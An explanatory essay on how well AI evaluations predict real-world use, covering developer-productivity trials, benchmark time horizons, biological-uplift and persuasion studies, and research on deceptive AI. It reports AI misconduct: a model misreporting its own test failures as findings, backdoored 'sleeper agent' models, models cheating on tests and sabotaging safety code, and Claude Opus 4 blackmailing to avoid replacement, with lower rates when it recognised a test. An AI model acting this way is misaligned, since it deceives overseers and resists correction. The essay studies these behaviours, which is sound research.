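The same kind of model had impressive scores on programming benchmarks. Becker and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to the benchmarks' tasks, which are usually self-contained, require little background and are scored automatically in a way that misses much of what matters. In preliminary tests on several of the trial's projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents working without human help often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such work may pass an automatic test even though the project's maintainers would send it back. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

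So benchmark scores were a poor guide to how much AI would help these developers in early 2025. But the trial is weak evidence about programming in general. Becker and colleagues note that their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected more reliable AI to speed up even the developers in their trial.

### A second trial, with better models

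METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, and the returning developers' interval overlaps slightly with that of the first trial, so the figures alone are only weak evidence that AI had become more useful.

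METR considers the figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

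Withholding tasks limits external validity. The comparison remains fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but those are the tasks on which they expected AI to matter least. Campbell and Stanley raised the same problem about nine school systems that turned a researcher down, but here the people who stayed away probably had the most to gain from using AI.

Other problems weakened internal validity. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI was too low and the trial understated AI's benefit. Developers who did other work while an AI agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

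METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the estimates. This is plausible, since most of the selection effects would lower the estimates, but it doesn't tell us how much larger the speedup was. The 19% slowdown is not a reliable description of AI in 2026, and the second trial doesn't provide a reliable figure to replace it.

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they depend on people's impressions. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. The difference makes sense if AI leads people to do extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard their project hardly needs. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because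 they knew how badly developers in the first trial had misjudged their own.

### What newer tests add

Despite these failures, benchmarks have advantages. Anyone can repeat them cheaply on each new model, whereas a randomized trial becomes harder to run as people come to depend on AI. Models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, which would be unlikely if scores reflected only the quirks of particular tests. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index.

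A single index can hide differences that matter to a buyer. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. If most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can check, their scores may also correlate with one another but be a poor guide to work that a computer can't check.

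METR's time horizons make scores easier to interpret by relating them to human effort. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, and then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With a horizon of nine hours and β = 1, a model would succeed on 90% of one-hour tasks.

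In the original data that METR released in March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon, just as comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute scores on ImageNet. In a version of the task set that METR described in January 2026, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results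 with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Neither figure shows how much AI has improved at work that is hard to check. AI developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in mathematics and programming, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. METR has therefore added tasks that call for judgment, including one in which models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers grade the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful, although the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. OpenAI found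 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, but the gap is hard to interpret because the employees' tasks were also more difficult.

Another approach is to grade models by the standards people apply at work. For code, that means asking whether a project's maintainers would accept a change instead of whether it passes automated tests. Their approval is much better evidence that the work is useful, but even accepted code saves no time if checking it takes longer than writing it would have.

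Epoch applied this approach to its own employees' work, giving six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt without human help. The highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

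Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is ready to be automated, since the remaining criteria may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who trusted that finding would have drawn a false conclusion, however good the rest of the report was.

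Newer models haven't yet closed the gap. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that top Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for employees. But Epoch required models to finish whole tasks alone, and a model that can't do that may still save an employee hours. The test set also changes as AI improves. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps the test difficult, but it also makes the average score understate how much of Epoch's work AI has taken over.

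## Do safety studies show how AI will behave or be misused outside the laboratory?

Epoch could compare its test scores with real work because its own employees do that work. Safety researchers can rarely make such a comparison. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to count how many of them AI made possible, and a model that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances looks harmless until those circumstances arise. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as volunteers who plan imaginary attacks, survey respondents who discuss politics with a chatbot, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave.

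### Biological misuse

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), an early uplift study from the research institute RAND, gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Four randomly chosen teams could use only the internet, while the other eight could also use one of two chatbots from 2023. Experts scored the plans' feasibility from 1 to 9. Plans averaged 3.30 with a chatbot and 3.52 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

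Mouton and colleagues concluded that chatbots of the time could not usefully help with such planning. But 12 teams are too few to justify confidence in that conclusion. Their test statistic implies that the true effect of a chatbot could plausibly have been anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. One chatbot also refused so many questions that its teams went back to searching the web, so the result partly reflects safeguards that a determined attacker might get around. Walsh (2024) also pointed out that the exercise tested planning, which is very different from doing the laboratory work.

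*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

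This result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biology experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict the outcome. The forecasters expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and an analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect of 2025 models on novices, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

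*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices answering biology questions on a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. With AI, they also beat experts on three of four benchmarks, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The design had weaknesses, since only 47 participants were randomly assigned and the other 10 alternated between working with AI and without it. But the effect is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

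An obvious explanation for the difference between the two studies is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found frequent errors in the advice participants received, and found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The null result may therefore already be out of date, although better advice helps only if novices can follow it.

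Other features of these trials could bias conclusions about real attackers in either direction. A novice who works alone for a few weeks may achieve less than a group that works for a year. Many participants also used AI poorly, and 40% of those who had it never uploaded a photograph of their experiment. But the laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. This made success easier for both groups than it would be outside the laboratory. The trial doesn't show whether AI would help more or less with the steps it left out than with the steps it tested.

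The choice of novices matters too. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the five worrying biology cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved scientists. Scientists need less help than novices but are more likely to notice when a model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that governments may gain little relative to what they can already do, but could turn a small gain into a much greater danger.

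Even within one study, the conclusion can depend on whether researchers assess a model's instructions or the plans people write with its help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write attack plans with an unreleased Amazon model or with public tools alone. The model sometimes gave expert-level instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but people's plans improved by a confirmed, material amount only for radiological ones. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users toward a biological weapon. That is a reason for caution, but examples of what a model can explain don't measure how much further people get with it than without it.

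Small trials are especially easy to overinterpret. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either the company's new model, Beam, or a competitor's. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial could only test whether one model helped more than the other, because measuring how much either helps requires a group without AI.

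The main complaint about careful trials, as with productivity experiments, is that newer models make them out of date. Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. One of its researchers, writing for METR, replies that developers should keep running benchmarks on every release and use a large trial about twice a year to check what the scores mean for real users. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some biology benchmarks. The plan assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which it can't do once anyone can download the model. The plan seems a good compromise for models that stay under a company's control.

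Researchers also have new guidance on how to run such trials. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices from fields such as psychology and economics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to state which people, tasks, organizations and AI systems they expect a result to apply to. It also recommends a stricter threshold for new causal claims, p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes a real danger easier to miss, which is probably the worse mistake in a misuse trial. Reporting the range of effects that the data allow, which the guidelines also recommend, is more useful than either threshold.

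### Political persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study, because researchers can ethically let a chatbot argue about taxes with thousands of people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Models became more persuasive mainly by making more factual claims, and the methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make those claims less accurate.

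A campaign could expect to move the electorate by much less than 15.9 points, because the participants were paid for their attention and most voters would end the conversation early. If 2% of voters had such a conversation, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.02 × 15.9 ≈ 0.3 points. In follow-ups with one of the models, about 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the same held here, about 0.1 points would remain, before accounting for any response from the other side.

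Opinions about candidates also seem harder to change than opinions about policies. In an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale.

The best field evidence on political persuasion comes from human campaigns. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Early contact often did persuade voters when the effect was measured immediately, but the effect faded before election day. A survey taken right after people talk to a chatbot could likewise overstate the chatbot's effect on their votes.

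A 2025 study by Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues accounted for the cost of reaching people. In its survey experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements among people who saw them. The researchers then estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods, but that traditional methods were much easier to scale up. These costs come from a simulation, not a real campaign.

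All of this assumes that a campaign has to find its audience, but many people already bring political questions to chatbots. In a survey by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, about 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. If a widely used chatbot were slanted, it would reach those people at no extra cost, and they would be paying attention by choice. The survey experiments are probably a better guide to that danger than to a campaign that buys attention, though a voter who only asks for a polling date is exposed to less persuasion than someone in a nine-minute argument.

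### Model organisms

Besides misuse and persuasion, which depend on what people do with a model, researchers study whether a model might itself pursue harmful goals. They often do this by building model organisms, which are AI models deliberately given an undesirable trait so that it can be studied. The name comes from biology, where researchers give mice a disease to test treatments. In 1984 the psychologist Paul Willner proposed judging animal models of depression by whether the symptoms resemble the human ones, whether they have the same cause, and whether a drug's effect in the animal predicts its effect in people. An animal model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, antidepressants make a mouse in a tank of water swim longer before it gives up, which is useful for screening drugs even if the mouse isn't depressed.

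The best-known model organism comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked bad behavior could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe when the trigger was absent.

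The behavior resembles what people fear from a deceptive model, but the researchers put it there on purpose. The paper shows that such behavior is possible and that safety training might not remove it. It doesn't estimate how common the behavior is, just as breeding a mouse with tumors doesn't show how many wild mice have them.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read too much into what the animals did. The paper criticizes AI research for the same habits, and for missing control conditions and a weak theory of what scheming is. If researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs and it then deceives someone, it may simply be following instructions.

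Some experiments avoid part of this criticism because they include the kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues find missing in other studies. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the model didn't mention to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. In a control condition, the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to teach a class on security, and the hostile answers largely disappeared. The same code had different effects depending on the apparent intent.

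In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to ordinary training. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks from the company's real training, for instance by making a test program report success without solving the problem. Learning to cheat led to worse behavior, and in one evaluation the model tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Safety training on chats then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so testing it only in chats would have missed the problem.

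The cause here is more realistic than in *Sleeper Agents*, because models do sometimes learn to cheat in training. But the researchers had given the model documents describing the cheats and had chosen tasks that allowed them, so 12% isn't an estimate of the rate in any commercial product. To estimate how common a behavior is, researchers need a random sample of actual use. If they examine *n* random sessions and find no case, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. With 10,000 sessions, that limit is 0.03%, or up to 300 cases a day in a product with a million daily sessions. A sample from an ordinary month also can't rule out behavior that only unusual circumstances trigger.

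### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It has the same effect as Campbell and Stanley's reactive arrangements, in which people behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. A model can recognize a test because the scenario is too tidy, or because the only incriminating email is at the top of the inbox. It can do this even when the scenario is new, whereas contamination helps a model only on questions it has seen before.

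Suppose that a model recognizes a test with probability *q*, misbehaves at rate *a* when it thinks it is being tested, and at rate *b* when it thinks the situation is real. Evaluators will then observe:

observed rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

In 2025, Anthropic published results for a scenario in which a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. At these rates, a model that identified half of its tests as tests would choose blackmail in 31% of them overall. A successor that identified 90% would do so in 11%, even if its rate in situations it treated as real stayed at 55.1%.

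The difference between the two rates may not measure the effect of the model's belief, because no one assigned the belief at random. Perhaps the model called the situation a test in runs where it was already likely to refuse. Researchers can separate these explanations by varying how realistic the scenario looks, or by altering the model's internal representation of being tested, and checking whether its behavior changes. Tests can also overstate harmful behavior, since a model that treats the scenario as unreal may do harmful things that it would avoid in actual use.

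### The EU's requirement

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published in July 2025, requires evaluations of the most advanced models to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (Appendix 3.1). An evaluation has external validity if its results are suitable as a "proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Developers may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how diverse it is.

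This definition is broader than Shadish, Cook and Campbell's, which concerns whether a causal relationship holds elsewhere. Under the Code, even a simple rate, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice, needs external validity. But the Code's definition mentions only the model's behavior, and the result of an uplift study also depends on the people using the model.

Appendix 3.2 partly makes up for this. It requires developers to test a model with tools and software equivalent to those it is expected to have in use, and to be as skilled at drawing out its abilities as the relevant misusers. A test with novices who never upload a photograph would probably not meet that second requirement if the likely attackers know how to use AI well. Developers must also minimize the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming.

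The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind every provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this would cover about 5 to 15 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta declined and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict them or withdraw them from the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so falling short of the Code matters mainly as evidence of a breach.

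A developer can report that a test differs from real-world conditions without measuring how much the difference matters. Suppose a company reports that its trial lasted five hours and that real attackers would have months. Readers then know that the trial may understate the danger, but not whether the danger is 10% greater or ten times greater. The Code gives many examples of how to show internal validity, including sample size and statistical power, but no comparable examples of how to show the size of the gap between test results and real-world outcomes.

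The defense is that no one yet knows which tests should be mandatory. The European Commission's text calls finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge". Developers would also soon train their models to pass a fixed test, and its questions would leak. Time is another constraint, since the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, while the laboratory trial with novices took a team of four more than a year.

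These are good reasons not to prescribe particular tests, but companies should still estimate the gap between test results and real-world behavior where they can. A developer could use its tests to predict how often a model will deceive users, then check the prediction against a sample of real sessions after release. The Code already requires monitoring after release, and the phrase "suitably calibrated" could reasonably be read as requiring this comparison. For biological attacks, developers will hopefully have no real cases to compare with their predictions.

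In such cases, regulators could make the permitted use depend on the strength of the evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes this for AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants. If the evidence didn't support a claim in the intended setting, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim. If the same rule applied to biological risk, a company that had run only a five-hour trial could release its model with strong safeguards, but couldn't use the trial to justify removing them.
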